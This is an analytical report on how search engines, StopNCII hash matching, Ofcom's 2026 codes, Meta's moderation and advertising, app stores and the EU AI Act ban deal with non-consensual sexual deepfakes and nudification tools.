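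This takes much less work than copying out addresses, but the person has to sign in to a Google account, give her full name, and look through the results to pick out the images. Neowin's *Bing and Google criticized for showing AI deepfake porn prominently in search* raised a similar objection to the older process, citing experts' concern that submitting addresses one by one can harm victims further. Google's current removal policy also covers cases where a woman's name or ordinary photograph appears on pornographic sites that have nothing to do with her.

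Google has promised to look for some images itself, without waiting for victims to find them in Search. *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* (Hunt, 2025) announced in September 2025 that Google would use hashes from StopNCII to find and remove matching images, starting "over the next few months". StopNCII is a British service that lets adults create these hashes, or codes, from their intimate images and share the codes with companies. Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and OnlyFans had already joined, and The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025) reported that advocates saw Google's step as significant but overdue.

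It is unclear whether the matching is running. Wong did not mention StopNCII when she listed Google's new protections five months later, and the duplicate check on the help page starts with a request to Google. If the hashes are in use, a woman who has a copy of the fake could have it blocked before it reaches Google's results, but she would still need to know that it exists.

### How Bing compares

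Microsoft also lets people ask for pages to be removed from Bing's results, but it has received worse press than Google. Bing did slightly worse than Google in NBC's test and clearly worse in Kristof's single search. According to Neowin, Microsoft was the only company that did not answer NBC's request for comment. Bing's choices also affect users of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine that told NBC it takes most of its links and images from Bing.

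Later tests covered searches for nudification tools instead of fakes of named people, so they provide no direct evidence about the 70% figure. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, tried three common search terms from a new account in Britain. On Bing, the top result was a tool for all three terms, and for one term every result linked to a tool. Results on Google and Yahoo were mixed, though each ranked a tool first at least once.

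Results had changed by November 2025. Lai (2025), in *A year on*, searched for three phrases on Google, Bing and Yahoo for Internet Matters, a British children's online safety charity. Lai had parental controls switched on at the broadband level and the engines' own filters set to blur or moderate. One phrase returned articles about nudification, with no tools near the top, on all three engines. Another returned tools in eight of ten first-page results on both Google and Bing, and in all seven on Yahoo. For the last phrase, tools made up nine of ten results on Google, two of ten on Bing and two of seven on Yahoo.

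Changing one word in the search can take the results from no tools to nine out of ten. This suggests the engine has cleaned up particular phrases, perhaps the ones reporters use, without a general rule against the tools. Three phrases are too few to show which engine is safer.

The best recent evidence on searches for named people is Shultz's audit of European politicians, which found leftover Google records from a deepfake site that the authorities had seized. But Shultz looked for whatever existed and didn't measure how high it ranked, so the audit can't confirm or refute Google's claim. Repeating NBC's 36 searches with the same settings would take little work and provide better evidence than the audit or Google's claim.

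### The attorneys general's letter

On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) described them as a bipartisan coalition. Their letter (State Attorneys General, 2025) asked the companies to describe how they "de-prioritize, restrict, and/or block" sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them, and to commit to doing more.

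The attorneys general based their argument on how search engines already handle other dangerous searches. Someone who searches for how to build a bomb mostly gets government pages and encyclopedia articles, and someone who searches for how to kill themselves gets helpline numbers. But searches for deepfake pornography or undressing apps brought up the material itself, direct links to tools, and ranked lists of the best ones. The only warning the attorneys general found was that safe search sometimes blurred the thumbnails.

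The suicide comparison is fairly weak because a person searching for a way to die is the one in danger, and a helpline number may save them. Someone looking for fakes of a colleague is a danger to her, and can scroll past a warning. The bomb comparison is closer because the searcher may hurt someone else. Search engines rank harmless pages above bomb-making instructions, and in 2024 Google promised to do roughly the same for searches that include a person's name. The letter's examples were general searches and searches for tools, for which Google had promised less.

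Ranking articles first can also backfire when the articles name the tools. Puglielli and Craanen found that after the press covered an early undressing app in 2019, requests for its output on the message board 4chan peaked within a week. When a British MP called for a ban on another app in 2021, Google searches for that app jumped. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that articles and sites linking to nudification tools ranked prominently on every search engine it examined. A search engine therefore needs to check where an article links, as well as whether the article contains nudity.

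The attorneys general made a request and set no deadline. They wrote that they respected the companies' free speech rights under the First Amendment and preferred not to test those rights. Goldstein-Street reported the following month in *WaState moves to stop spread of deepfake porn online* that Microsoft had declined to comment on the letter. Google announced its StopNCII plan less than four weeks after the letter, but Hunt did not present the plan as a reply, and hashes of victims' images don't affect searches for tools.

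When Lai tested three phrases three months after the letter, most of Google's first page of results for two of them still consisted of tools. Over the following winter, unpaid search results brought 40.3 million visits to the ten most popular nudification sites, about seven times as many as all social media platforms combined.

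## StopNCII: matching copies of known images

Google's ranking changes affect what people find without anyone deciding whether a particular image is a deepfake. Hash matching requires a decision about each image, but ideally only once, because software then recognises copies wherever a participating company checks for them.

StopNCII is the best-known hash-matching service for adults. Meta developed it with SWGfL, a British online safety charity whose Revenge Porn Helpline has run it since late 2021. People in any country can use it. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* said that it doesn't work for AI-generated images, but StopNCII's *FAQ* includes deepfakes in its definition of NCII and invites people to submit them.

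### From a phone to a hash bank

Suppose the classmate in the bedroom picture gets hold of a copy of the fake. She would go through these steps:

1. She checks that she is eligible. According to *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, the service's home page, she must be the person shown, be over 18 now, have been 18 or older when the image was taken, still have the file, and be nude, semi-nude or engaged in a sexual act in it.
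2. She selects the file, and software computes its hash on her own device.
3. Her device sends the hash to StopNCII. The image stays with her, and she can delete it afterwards.
4. StopNCII gives her a case number and a PIN, adds the hash to its bank and sends it to its partner companies.
5. The partners compare the hash with images on their services, including new uploads.
6. If an image matches, the partner checks it against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them.

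StopNCII is inconsistent about what happens after a partner finds a match. In one *FAQ* answer, it says the partner will remove the image, but in others it says the partner will review it first. *How StopNCII.org Works* also says removal depends on the partner's policy. A matching hash therefore doesn't guarantee removal, and two partners could treat the same picture differently.

The service collects very little information. It doesn't need a name or an email address, and it keeps IP addresses for up to 30 days without linking them to cases. This probably encourages people to use it who would never send a nude picture to a stranger. But if the classmate loses her PIN, StopNCII can't recover it, so she can no longer check her case or withdraw the hash. Even if she has the PIN and withdraws the hash, partner companies may keep acting on it.

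People who were under 18 in the images can use a separate service, *Take It Down*, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. (It is not the same as the US law of that name.) Like StopNCII, the service computes the hash on the person's device and shares only the hash. NCMEC tells children to use only files already on their device, and not to send, share or download an image in order to submit it. This is sensible, given the laws against possessing such images. But a girl who knows that boys at her school have a fake of her can't use the service unless she already has a copy.

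The age rules depend on how old the person was when the image was taken, so they fit photographs better than deepfakes. If someone makes a fake of a 19-year-old from a school photograph taken when she was 16, it isn't obvious which service she should use.

### How PDQ compares two images

StopNCII uses two perceptual hashing algorithms, PDQ and PhotoDNA, for photographs. PDQ, which Meta released as open source in 2019, converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it and describes its broad patterns of light and dark with 256 numbers. Numbers above the median become 1s and the rest become 0s, which gives a 256-bit code that contains no information about who is in the picture.

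Software compares two codes by counting the positions where they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two positions. Under the usual PDQ rule, two images match if their codes differ in 31 bits or fewer, about 12% of the total. A platform can choose a stricter or looser threshold.

Here is how that works for the classmate's fake, with an illustrative figure for the recompressed copy:

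| Image compared with the hashed fake | Bits that differ | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| The same file | 0 | Yes |
| The same picture, recompressed by an app | 6 | Yes |
| A new fake of her, made from a different photograph | About 128 | No |
| A stranger's holiday photo | About 128 | No |

The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, because each bit is as likely to disagree as to agree. The hash of a new fake of the same woman therefore differs from the old fake's hash about as much as the hash of a stranger's holiday photo does, even though the new fake does her the same harm.

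If the bits were independent coin flips, two unrelated pictures would have less than a 1 in 10^36 chance of differing in 31 bits or fewer. Real pictures often share features, such as a pale figure in the middle of a dark room, so accidental matches are far more likely than that. These matches matter because large platforms make so many comparisons: a platform that receives 10 million images a day and checks them against 2 million hashes makes 20 trillion comparisons a day.

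Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million daily uploads are abusive, as in the earlier example about feeds, and 200 of those are copies of images in a bank of 2 million hashes. If one comparison in a trillion produces an accidental match, the platform gets 20 false matches a day alongside 200 true ones, so 91% of its matches are right. If it loosens the threshold and one comparison in a billion matches by accident, it gets 20,000 false matches a day and only 1% of its matches are right. The number of false matches also grows with the bank, so a threshold that works for 2 million hashes may be too loose for 20 million.

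At the stricter setting, matching is far more precise than the nudity classifier in the earlier example, which was right in fewer than 1% of its flags. But matching finds at most 200 of the 1,000 abusive images, because the other 800 aren't in the bank.

Videos get weaker protection than photographs because StopNCII hashes them with MD5, a cryptographic algorithm that recognises only exact copies. If any part of the file changes, MD5 produces a completely different code. StopNCII suggests also hashing a few screenshots of the video, which could at least catch its thumbnail. Altered copies of photographs can escape matching too, so StopNCII asks people to hash each altered version separately.

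### Leaked photographs and deepfakes

StopNCII can sometimes block an image before anyone posts it. If a woman's ex-boyfriend threatens to publish a nude photo she sent him, she probably still has the original. She can hash it right away, and if he then uploads it to Instagram, the upload should match the hash.

A woman usually has no copy of a deepfake until someone shows it to her, and by then it may have spread through her school or workplace. StopNCII can then only stop further uploads. Blackmail is an exception if the blackmailer sends her the fake as proof.

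The requirement to have the image is a serious obstacle for people shown in deepfakes. The friend who spotted the classmate's picture can't submit it for her, because StopNCII accepts hashes only from the person shown. Screenshots are allowed, although the original works better. The woman in the tight-dress video on Instagram would have had to find the video, and StopNCII might still have turned her down because she was clothed.

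STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes a critic who argued that responsibility should lie with the sites and their moderators. Jess Smith of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said that under its new recommendation "you need to report it once", because every service covered could receive the hash. That is true of one leaked photograph, but each new deepfake needs its own report. If someone makes 50 fakes of a woman, she has to obtain and hash all 50. StopNCII takes up to 20 at a time and doesn't let her add to an existing case, so she would have three cases, each with its own number and PIN.

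People can make fakes much faster than others can hash them. StopNCII took four years to reach 2 million images, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok made more sexualized images than that in 11 days. Many of those would not qualify for StopNCII, but even a small fraction would be a lot for the women in them to hash.

Platforms could spare victims some of this work by hashing the images their own moderators remove. In SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, Meta's head of women's safety, Cindy Southworth, promised that Meta would "soon" share hashes of images and videos it had removed from its apps. One successful report on Instagram could then help block the same fake on Reddit, even if the victim never had a copy. Someone would still have to report the fake first, or Meta would have to find it.

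### Two million hashes and 17 partners

StopNCII's latest total, published in November 2025, is 2 million images and more than 785,000 cases, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The number of images had grown by 97% in a year. The Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse* (2024) reports that it passed 1 million in November 2024, up 130% on the year before. About 12,000 people created cases in the service's first year.

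These totals reflect how many people have found and trusted the service, not how many uploads it has blocked. A single hash may have blocked many uploads or none. Nobody at StopNCII sees the images, so the charity could learn how many are deepfakes only by asking the people who submit them.

The Revenge Porn Helpline's figures for ordinary removal requests are more informative because the helpline knows what happened to the images it reported. Helpline staff reported 20,841 images for removal in 2025, up from 15,518 the year before, and 94% of the content came down, according to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*. People hashed far more images in a similar period, about a million.

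SWGfL listed 17 partners in November 2025. Three belong to Meta (Facebook, Instagram and Threads). The others are TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, Patreon, Microsoft Bing, the link-shortening service Bitly, Aylo, OnlyFans, RedGIFS, PlayHouse, Vivastreet and F2F. Aylo and OnlyFans are important members because they allow nudity, so they can't remove these images under a general nudity ban.

Google, Telegram and Discord weren't on the list, though Google had announced two months earlier that it planned to use the hashes. Bumble, a dating company, joined around 2022, according to SWGfL's *New Industry Partners Join StopNCII.org*, but was no longer listed by 2025. The list may also leave out some organisations that use the hashes. StopNCII says in *Programme Partners* that it publicly lists those that take part in its full programme, which also includes events and working groups.

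The more important gap is the companies that would never want to join. A site that makes its money from deepfakes would lose its content if it blocked them, so a voluntary scheme tends to attract services for which fakes are a nuisance.

StopNCII doesn't cover encrypted messages, because the messaging service can't see the images to compare them with known ones. Classmates can therefore share a fake in an encrypted group chat without the matching system detecting it.

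### Hashes that nobody has checked

StopNCII can't confirm that a hash comes from an intimate image, or that the person who submitted it is the person shown. Someone could submit a hash of a news photograph by mistake, or one of a performer's published work out of spite.

StopNCII can't verify hashes without giving up the privacy that makes the service attractive. Someone would have to look at the images and check people's identities, and many victims would understandably refuse.

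In effect, a hash is an anonymous claim that the image shows a real person who did not consent. The claim is usually some evidence, since few people would bother to submit a hash of a picture that doesn't matter to them. But a platform that automatically removed every match would let anonymous submitters decide which images stay up.

A moderator who checks the first match can catch the simplest errors, such as a hash of a news photograph. But if the picture is a nude of a performer, the moderator can't tell whether the performer or a jealous former partner submitted the hash. A site that keeps records of performers' consent could check them, but Reddit or X may have no such records.

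StopNCII lets anyone who appears in an intimate image hash it, even if someone else appears in it too. If one of two performers regrets a scene and hashes it, the other could lose work that she was happy to publish. Putting the objector first seems right as a rule, but it means that a platform may remove a consenting person's post even when the person who submitted the hash was honest.

### What Ofcom recommends

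Until 2026, companies could decide whether to use hash matching to detect intimate images of adults. In May 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend it under Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) aims for services to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

Social networks and other services where users share content come under measure ICU C14, which Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out. Search engines come under ICS C8, in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026). Together they cover:

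| Service | Risk of intimate image abuse at which the measure applies |
|---|---|
| Pornography services of any size | High |
| File-storage and file-sharing services of any size | High |
| Other services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users | High |
| Large services (over 7 million monthly UK users) | Medium or high |
| Large general search engines | Any |

A general discussion forum with 50,000 British users falls outside the measure even if its risk is high, though it still has a legal duty to deal with illegal content. Services also assess their own risk, so a company that wants to avoid the work has a reason to rate its risk low. Ofcom would then have to challenge that rating.

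The measures are recommendations. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026), a company that follows them counts as complying with the relevant duties, while one that does something else has to show that its method also meets those duties. Social networks need to use matching only "where technically feasible", a condition Ofcom didn't include for search engines.

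Ofcom's measure for social networks covers only content that people share publicly, so it excludes private group chats. Services should check what they already host within a reasonable time, and check new uploads before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. They should use perceptual hashing, but may use cryptographic hashing for videos if their database doesn't support anything better. StopNCII's MD5 codes for videos fit that exception.

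About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the proposal. The department reported broad support but singled out one concern, that databases of unverified hashes could lead services to flag harmless pictures. Ofcom's measures address this by saying that a service should treat the first upload that matches an unverified hash as suspicious and review it. After that, the service may remove further matches automatically if it has good reason to trust its system.

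If the service changes its matching threshold, the next match counts as a first match again. This makes sense because a looser threshold picks up different pictures, and the earlier review provides little information about them.

Reviewing matches shouldn't take many people. Even if all 2 million StopNCII hashes matched something on one platform, and each review took 30 seconds, the work would take about 2,100 eight-hour shifts, or roughly nine people working for a year. Most hashes will probably never match anything. The classifier in the earlier example would need more than a hundred reviewers every day.

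But the review may not establish whether the person consented. In its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), Ofcom describes the review as a way to determine "whether the content is an intimate image", and accepts that software could do this instead. A nudity classifier would then reject the hash of the news photograph but approve the malicious hash of a performer's work. The performer could appeal, but would need to persuade the service that she had agreed to the post.

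Ofcom also expects services to remove hashes that don't belong in their databases. If a moderator finds that a matched picture is harmless, the service can delete the stored hash on that basis alone only if the picture's hash matches it exactly. A near match might be a coincidence, and deleting the hash would then leave a real victim unprotected.

After the first match, Ofcom leaves the amount of human review to each service. It suggests more review when the service uses unverified hashes or a loose threshold, and less when the system is reliable and waiting for a moderator would leave an abusive image online. Services should consider how a mistake would harm the uploader, including through lost income, and how quickly they could reverse it. They should also look for abusive images that matching missed, for example by checking users' reports.

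Ofcom lists a lower ranking among the possible harms of a mistake by a search engine. A search engine that finds a match can therefore respond by demoting the image, while a social network that concludes a post is illegal has to take it down swiftly. Demotion seems a weak response to a confirmed match, because the usual reason for demoting an image is uncertainty about it, which a confirmed match removes.

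Services have to review the balance between precision and recall at least every six months and keep a written record of how they chose it. Ofcom's measures don't require them to publish that record, so users may never learn how strict the matching is.

### Enforcement since September 2026

The measures came into force on 30 September 2026. Three weeks earlier, Ofcom (2026) had warned companies that breaking their duties could cost them up to 10% of global annual revenue. It also announced a partnership with SWGfL, which will share evidence about what works. SWGfL has the relevant expertise, but it runs the database that Ofcom recommends, so it isn't a neutral judge of how well that database performs.

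Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) focuses on adult sites and instant messaging, which the regulator considers particularly risky. By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services. Several were adopting StopNCII's hashes, and several others had blocked UK visitors instead.

A site that blocks all visitors from Britain could help some British victims more than hash matching would, even if the block looks like a way of dodging the rules. For a woman in Leeds, it would keep out most people who know her, and it covers every fake on the site, including those nobody has hashed. The images stay online for everyone outside Britain, so the block does nothing for a woman in Dublin or Toronto.

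In October Ofcom also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name. It is examining whether they took proportionate steps to keep intimate image abuse off their services and to remove it quickly. Ofcom (2026) had already opened an investigation into the provider of two image boards in March, before the hash-matching measures existed.

On 16 November Ofcom announced further rules for platforms on child sexual abuse material, after consulting on a wider package of proposals in its *Online Safety* (2025). It had already fast-tracked the package's intimate-image measures. It also planned to consult before the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect a new British requirement to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report.

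It is too early to tell whether the measures reduce abuse. Ofcom expects them to reduce it materially, but in its memorandum the government acknowledged a lack of robust quantitative evidence about their impact. The most useful figures would be the number of uploads each service blocked, the share of matches that were wrong, and the number of intimate images users reported after matching missed them. The last figure would show how much of the problem consists of new images, which hash banks cannot catch.

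## Meta: two reported images and the adverts for undressing apps

StopNCII lets people choose which images of themselves go into its hash bank, whereas Meta's staff choose what goes into the company's own banks. In 2024 the Oversight Board reviewed how Meta had handled two AI-made nudes of famous women, one Indian and one American. Meta's software automatically deleted the image of the American woman, but the image of the Indian woman stayed on Instagram after a user reported it and then appealed.

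### What happened to each image

The Indian image showed a nude woman from behind, with her face visible. According to the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), the description of the Instagram account that posted it said the account shared only AI-generated images of Indian women, and the hashtags also indicated that the image was made with AI. A reviewer could easily have concluded that the image was synthetic.

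A user reported the post as pornography, and Meta's system closed the report when nobody at Meta had read it within 48 hours. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too, also without review. The user then went to the Board, and Meta decided that leaving the image up had been a mistake only after the Board took the case. Meta's *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024) announced the case on 16 April 2024, by which time Meta had removed both images. Meta later disabled the account.

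The American image showed a public figure, named in the caption, nude and being groped. Someone posted it in a Facebook group for AI creations. Another user had posted an identical image earlier, and Meta's specialists had removed it and added it to a bank. The software therefore recognised the new copy and deleted it. The person who posted it appealed, saying they had meant to entertain people, and the system closed the appeal without a review. Closing appeals automatically can also hurt someone whose harmless picture matches a bank by mistake.

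Meta told the Board that it could close any report this way, except one about child sexual abuse material, if its software had not detected a high likelihood of a violation and nobody had reviewed the report within 48 hours.

This can be a sensible way to save reviewers' time, depending on how good the classifier is. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 reported posts are abusive. A classifier with 95% recall leaves 9,430 posts unflagged, and only 25 of those are abusive. At 30 seconds a post, a reviewer would need about three hours to find each one. If the classifier catches only half of the abusive posts, because the rest look like lawful ones, 250 are left among 9,655 unflagged posts. A reviewer would then find one about every 19 minutes, which makes closing those reports much harder to defend.

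The Indian image was probably hard for software to catch. Meta said the image didn't break its nudity rule, which banned close-ups of nude buttocks, because it wasn't a close-up. It instead broke the rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in Meta's bullying and harassment policy. To apply that rule, somebody has to realise that the picture is a manipulated image of a real person.

The Board considered whether reports of sexual deepfakes should also be exempt from automatic closing. It made no recommendation because it didn't know enough about how Meta used the practice elsewhere, though it warned that even a 48-hour wait could do harm.

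### Who gets into the image bank

Even after removing the Indian image, Meta didn't add it to a bank until the Board asked why it hadn't. Meta explained that it had learned from press reports that the American image was spreading, and that there had been no such reports about the Indian one.

Removing an image from Facebook or Instagram doesn't automatically add it to a bank, a collection of images whose copies Meta's software deletes. Meta's internal teams generally have to approve each request to add an image, because banking can lead to too many deletions. This caution is reasonable, since banking a harmless picture by mistake deletes every copy of it rather than one person's post.

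The same arithmetic applies to a real deepfake that Meta leaves out of the bank. Suppose people post 200 copies. If the deepfake is in the bank, one decision deals with all of them. If it isn't, someone has to find and report each copy, and if reviewers reach only half of the reports before the system closes them, 100 copies stay up.

Press coverage can confirm that the woman is real, that she didn't agree to the image and that it is spreading, but almost no private person gets any. The classmate in the bedroom picture could persuade Meta to delete one copy and still have to report the next. Even the Indian woman, a public figure, had no coverage that Meta noticed.

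Meta could instead bank every image that a reviewer confirms is a sexual deepfake, and have a person check the first match, much as Ofcom now recommends for unverified hashes. One successful report would then be enough to bank a deepfake of a woman who isn't a public figure.

Meta also chose not to give strikes (marks against an account that can lead to restrictions) to people whose posts the bank deleted, because some might not have known that the image was fake or unwanted. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims, told the Board that light penalties let abusers carry on, because they often post a video jointly from two accounts and Meta punishes only one. The Board asked Meta to reconsider that decision, since users could by then appeal some strikes.

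### What the Board asked for, and what Meta did

The Board made four recommendations in July 2024. Meta has to respond to such recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. The last column gives their status as reported in the Board's 2026 decision on the woman in the tight dress.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply, September 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the "derogatory sexualized photoshop" rule into the policy on adult sexual exploitation | Did not expect to move it | Meta considers this done, because it added AI imagery to that policy; the Board disagrees |
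| Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" | Did not expect to | Unchanged |
| Replace "photoshop" with a broader term | Agreed | Meta was still updating the wording |
| Treat signs that AI made or altered an image as evidence of non-consent | Would assess whether it was feasible | Meta still doesn't treat them as evidence |

The fourth recommendation would have made the most difference. Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate imagery requires some sign that the person didn't consent, while the photoshop rule requires none, because Meta presumes that nobody wants to be the subject of such an image. Meta objected that adding "non-consensual" to the photoshop rule would make reviewers look for evidence and so let more images through. That is a reasonable objection to the second recommendation alone, but it fails if Meta also adopts the fourth, because the manipulation would then count as evidence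 that the person didn't consent.

Meta also raised the case of people who share AI-made images willingly, and did so again in 2026. It listed their reasons as "empowerment, art, or entertainment". The person who posted the groping image also used entertainment as an excuse.

The Board considered asking Meta to presume that every intimate image is non-consensual. It decided against this because it thought Meta would delete too many lawful posts and its automated tools couldn't apply such a rule.

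Moving the rule could affect whether anyone uses it. The RATI Foundation, which had helped people get AI-made sexual images taken off Meta's services, had never heard of the photoshop rule. It had reported the images under nudity, child exploitation or adult sexual exploitation. If a specialist charity didn't know which rule applied, an ordinary user choosing from a menu is unlikely to.

In October 2025, Meta extended its NCII rule to cover AI-generated images, which the Board called a necessary step. Meta has also introduced a separate form with an option for deepfakes. At the time of the 2026 decision, only residents of Texas and Florida could use the form, though Meta was extending it to the rest of the United States. The Board classed the case of the woman in the tight-dress video under Colombia, Mexico and Peru, where the form wasn't available.

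A change in wording seems to have weakened the NCII rule. The version the Board quoted in 2024 required an image to be non-commercial *or* produced in a private setting, while the version it quoted in 2026 requires both. Read literally, the newer rule doesn't cover a fake that someone sells. The Board had asked Meta to drop this condition for AI images. Meta would still delete explicit fakes under its nudity rule, so the gap mostly matters for suggestive ones.

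### Adverts that Meta approved

Some people post sexual deepfakes as a form of advertising. Research for the 2024 case found that people who post them may want to harass someone, build an audience, make money from a page or send viewers to pornographic sites. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, reported in 2023 that the trade in these images had grown from custom orders on small forums into an automated business that markets itself.

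Such businesses can also pay Meta to show their adverts to strangers. AI Forensics found at least 3,000 pornographic adverts, which included AI-generated images, video and audio. The Oversight Board noted this when it urged Meta to audit its advertising. The count covered pornographic adverts in general, so it doesn't show how many promoted nudification tools or how many people saw them.

Meta has taken some action against undressing tools. *Sexualized images on X*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems, reports that Meta blocked searches for terms such as "nudify" and, in 2025, sued a company that had advertised these tools on Meta's services. According to the same article, later research by Indicator found that the problem was still widespread.

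Neither measure is likely to end the adverts. Blocking a search term stops only people who are already looking for a tool, and adverts also reach people who aren't. The lawsuit could deter other advertisers, since a court case costs more than a rejected advert. But it targeted a single company, and others can keep buying adverts unless Meta rejects them in review.

Outsiders also struggle to check whether the adverts are disappearing. AlgorithmWatch complained that researchers must accept burdensome rules to get Meta's data through its official tool, and that some of these rules make it harder to report abusive content. AlgorithmWatch had obtained data from Apple and Google for its research on nudification tools while still negotiating with Meta.

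### Why adverts are a different kind of failure

Meta has less excuse for running adverts for undressing apps than for leaving a sexual deepfake up on Instagram, where it can fairly point to the number of uploads and the difficulty of judging consent. It reviews adverts before they run, so it has a chance to stop them before anyone sees them. It also doesn't need to identify a particular woman or find out what she agreed to, because an app that offers to undress anyone in a photograph is meant for use on people who haven't consented.

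Meta can also be more cautious with adverts than with posts. The earlier 20-to-1 ratio put the threshold for deleting a post at about 5%. Suppose holding an advert for a day while someone checks it does a tenth as much harm as deleting a post. If approving an advert for a nudification tool is as bad as missing one deepfake, Meta should hold any advert with more than about a 0.5% chance of promoting such a tool. The right threshold is probably lower still, because one advert could lead to many deepfakes.

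Because advertisers pay Meta, it has an incentive to review adverts too loosely, even if nobody there wants adverts for undressing apps. Stricter review would lose Meta some revenue and delay honest advertisers, who would complain. If review is too lax, Meta keeps the money and, as with ordinary posts, most of the harm falls on the women pictured.

Profit is too simple an explanation for why Meta approves these adverts. They probably bring in very little compared with its total advertising income, and they expose it to lawsuits, regulators and bad press. Advertisers who expect a rejection also have a reason to hide what they sell, and some would get through a careful review. But concealment doesn't easily explain the adverts AI Forensics found, because Meta deleted the same images when ordinary accounts posted them.

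### Apps in the Apple and Google stores

Apple and Google also check apps before listing them and take a share of many sales. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in either store that were specifically aimed at making nudes, and concluded that the companies had apparently succeeded in banning them. But Google's first results for one search term included pages that listed and promoted nudification websites.

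Eight months later, in July 2026, the San Francisco City Attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 apps that used AI to make explicit deepfakes, according to PrimeTel's *Big Tech under fire as regulators demand total wipeout of AI nudify* (2026). Either the apps arrived after the Dutch search, or they did not present themselves as nudification tools. The second would be more worrying, because an app store can easily ban an app that advertises undressing but would have to test a photo editor to find out whether it can undress people.

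In October 2025 the European Commission also asked Apple and Google how they kept children from downloading nudification apps from their stores, as eNCA's *EU grills Apple, Snapchat, YouTube over risks to children* reported. It asked both companies broader questions fourteen months later, on the day a ban on nudification tools began to apply.

### The European ban

The ban is part of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Parliament's work on it followed an outcry over nude images made by Grok, according to Courthouse News' *EU lawmakers back ban on sexualized AI deepfakes*. Parliament passed the final law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

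Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company that provides an AI system breaks the ban in either of two situations:

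1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes, and the company hasn't built in reasonable safeguards.

The second condition is more ambitious because it covers general image generators as well as tools sold for undressing people. It also spares their makers from having to judge consent, which platforms fail to do. An image generator can't determine whether the woman in a photograph agreed, but its maker can have it refuse to undress anyone.

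The ban would probably not have covered the tight-dress video. The woman was clothed, and the law covers intimate parts and explicit activities. It also exempts edits that don't expose more of the body than the original did.

The EU ban covers users only in part. Its text refers to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the ban applies to anyone who uses an app to make such images, but a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate on his phone is probably outside it. Any case against him would depend on national criminal law.

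Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized businesses the limit is the lower of the two. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. That might not worry a profitable business, so for small operators an order to stop offering the tool matters more than the fine.

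National authorities and the EU's AI Office share the job of enforcement. When Parliament voted, many national authorities still lacked the legal powers they needed, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. Victims can also go directly to court without waiting for the authorities. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban works are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

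On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also sent questions to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers the risks that large online services create. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, what they were doing to stop people from downloading illegal apps, and how they were dealing with related risks. These are requests for information, not findings that the companies broke the law.

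The Commission calls app stores "often the main way users access these apps" and names search engines as another route, but it gives no figures. Much of the trade happens on websites, which people can reach without an app store. The ban's first day suggests it would be a mistake to leave those websites to search engines and the toolmakers.

That afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that the tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has been the target of deepfakes, compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

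One afternoon is too soon to judge a law, particularly one that relies on authorities to investigate before they act. But even full enforcement would have a limited effect on these sites, because only about one in six of their visits in October came from the EU (a little over 6 million of more than 38 million worldwide).

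## X: from the Taylor Swift images to Grok

In late January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts. It stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account that posted it. X's software also increased the audience by listing "Taylor Swift AI" as a trending topic in some regions.

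On 27 January X blocked searches for Swift's name, calling this a temporary precaution, and it lifted the block about two days later. The block hid concert news and fans' posts as well as the fakes, and it did not affect copies in people's feeds. Because Swift has never published explicit pictures of herself, X could instead have hidden only the explicit results for her name, much as Google now does for people who ask.

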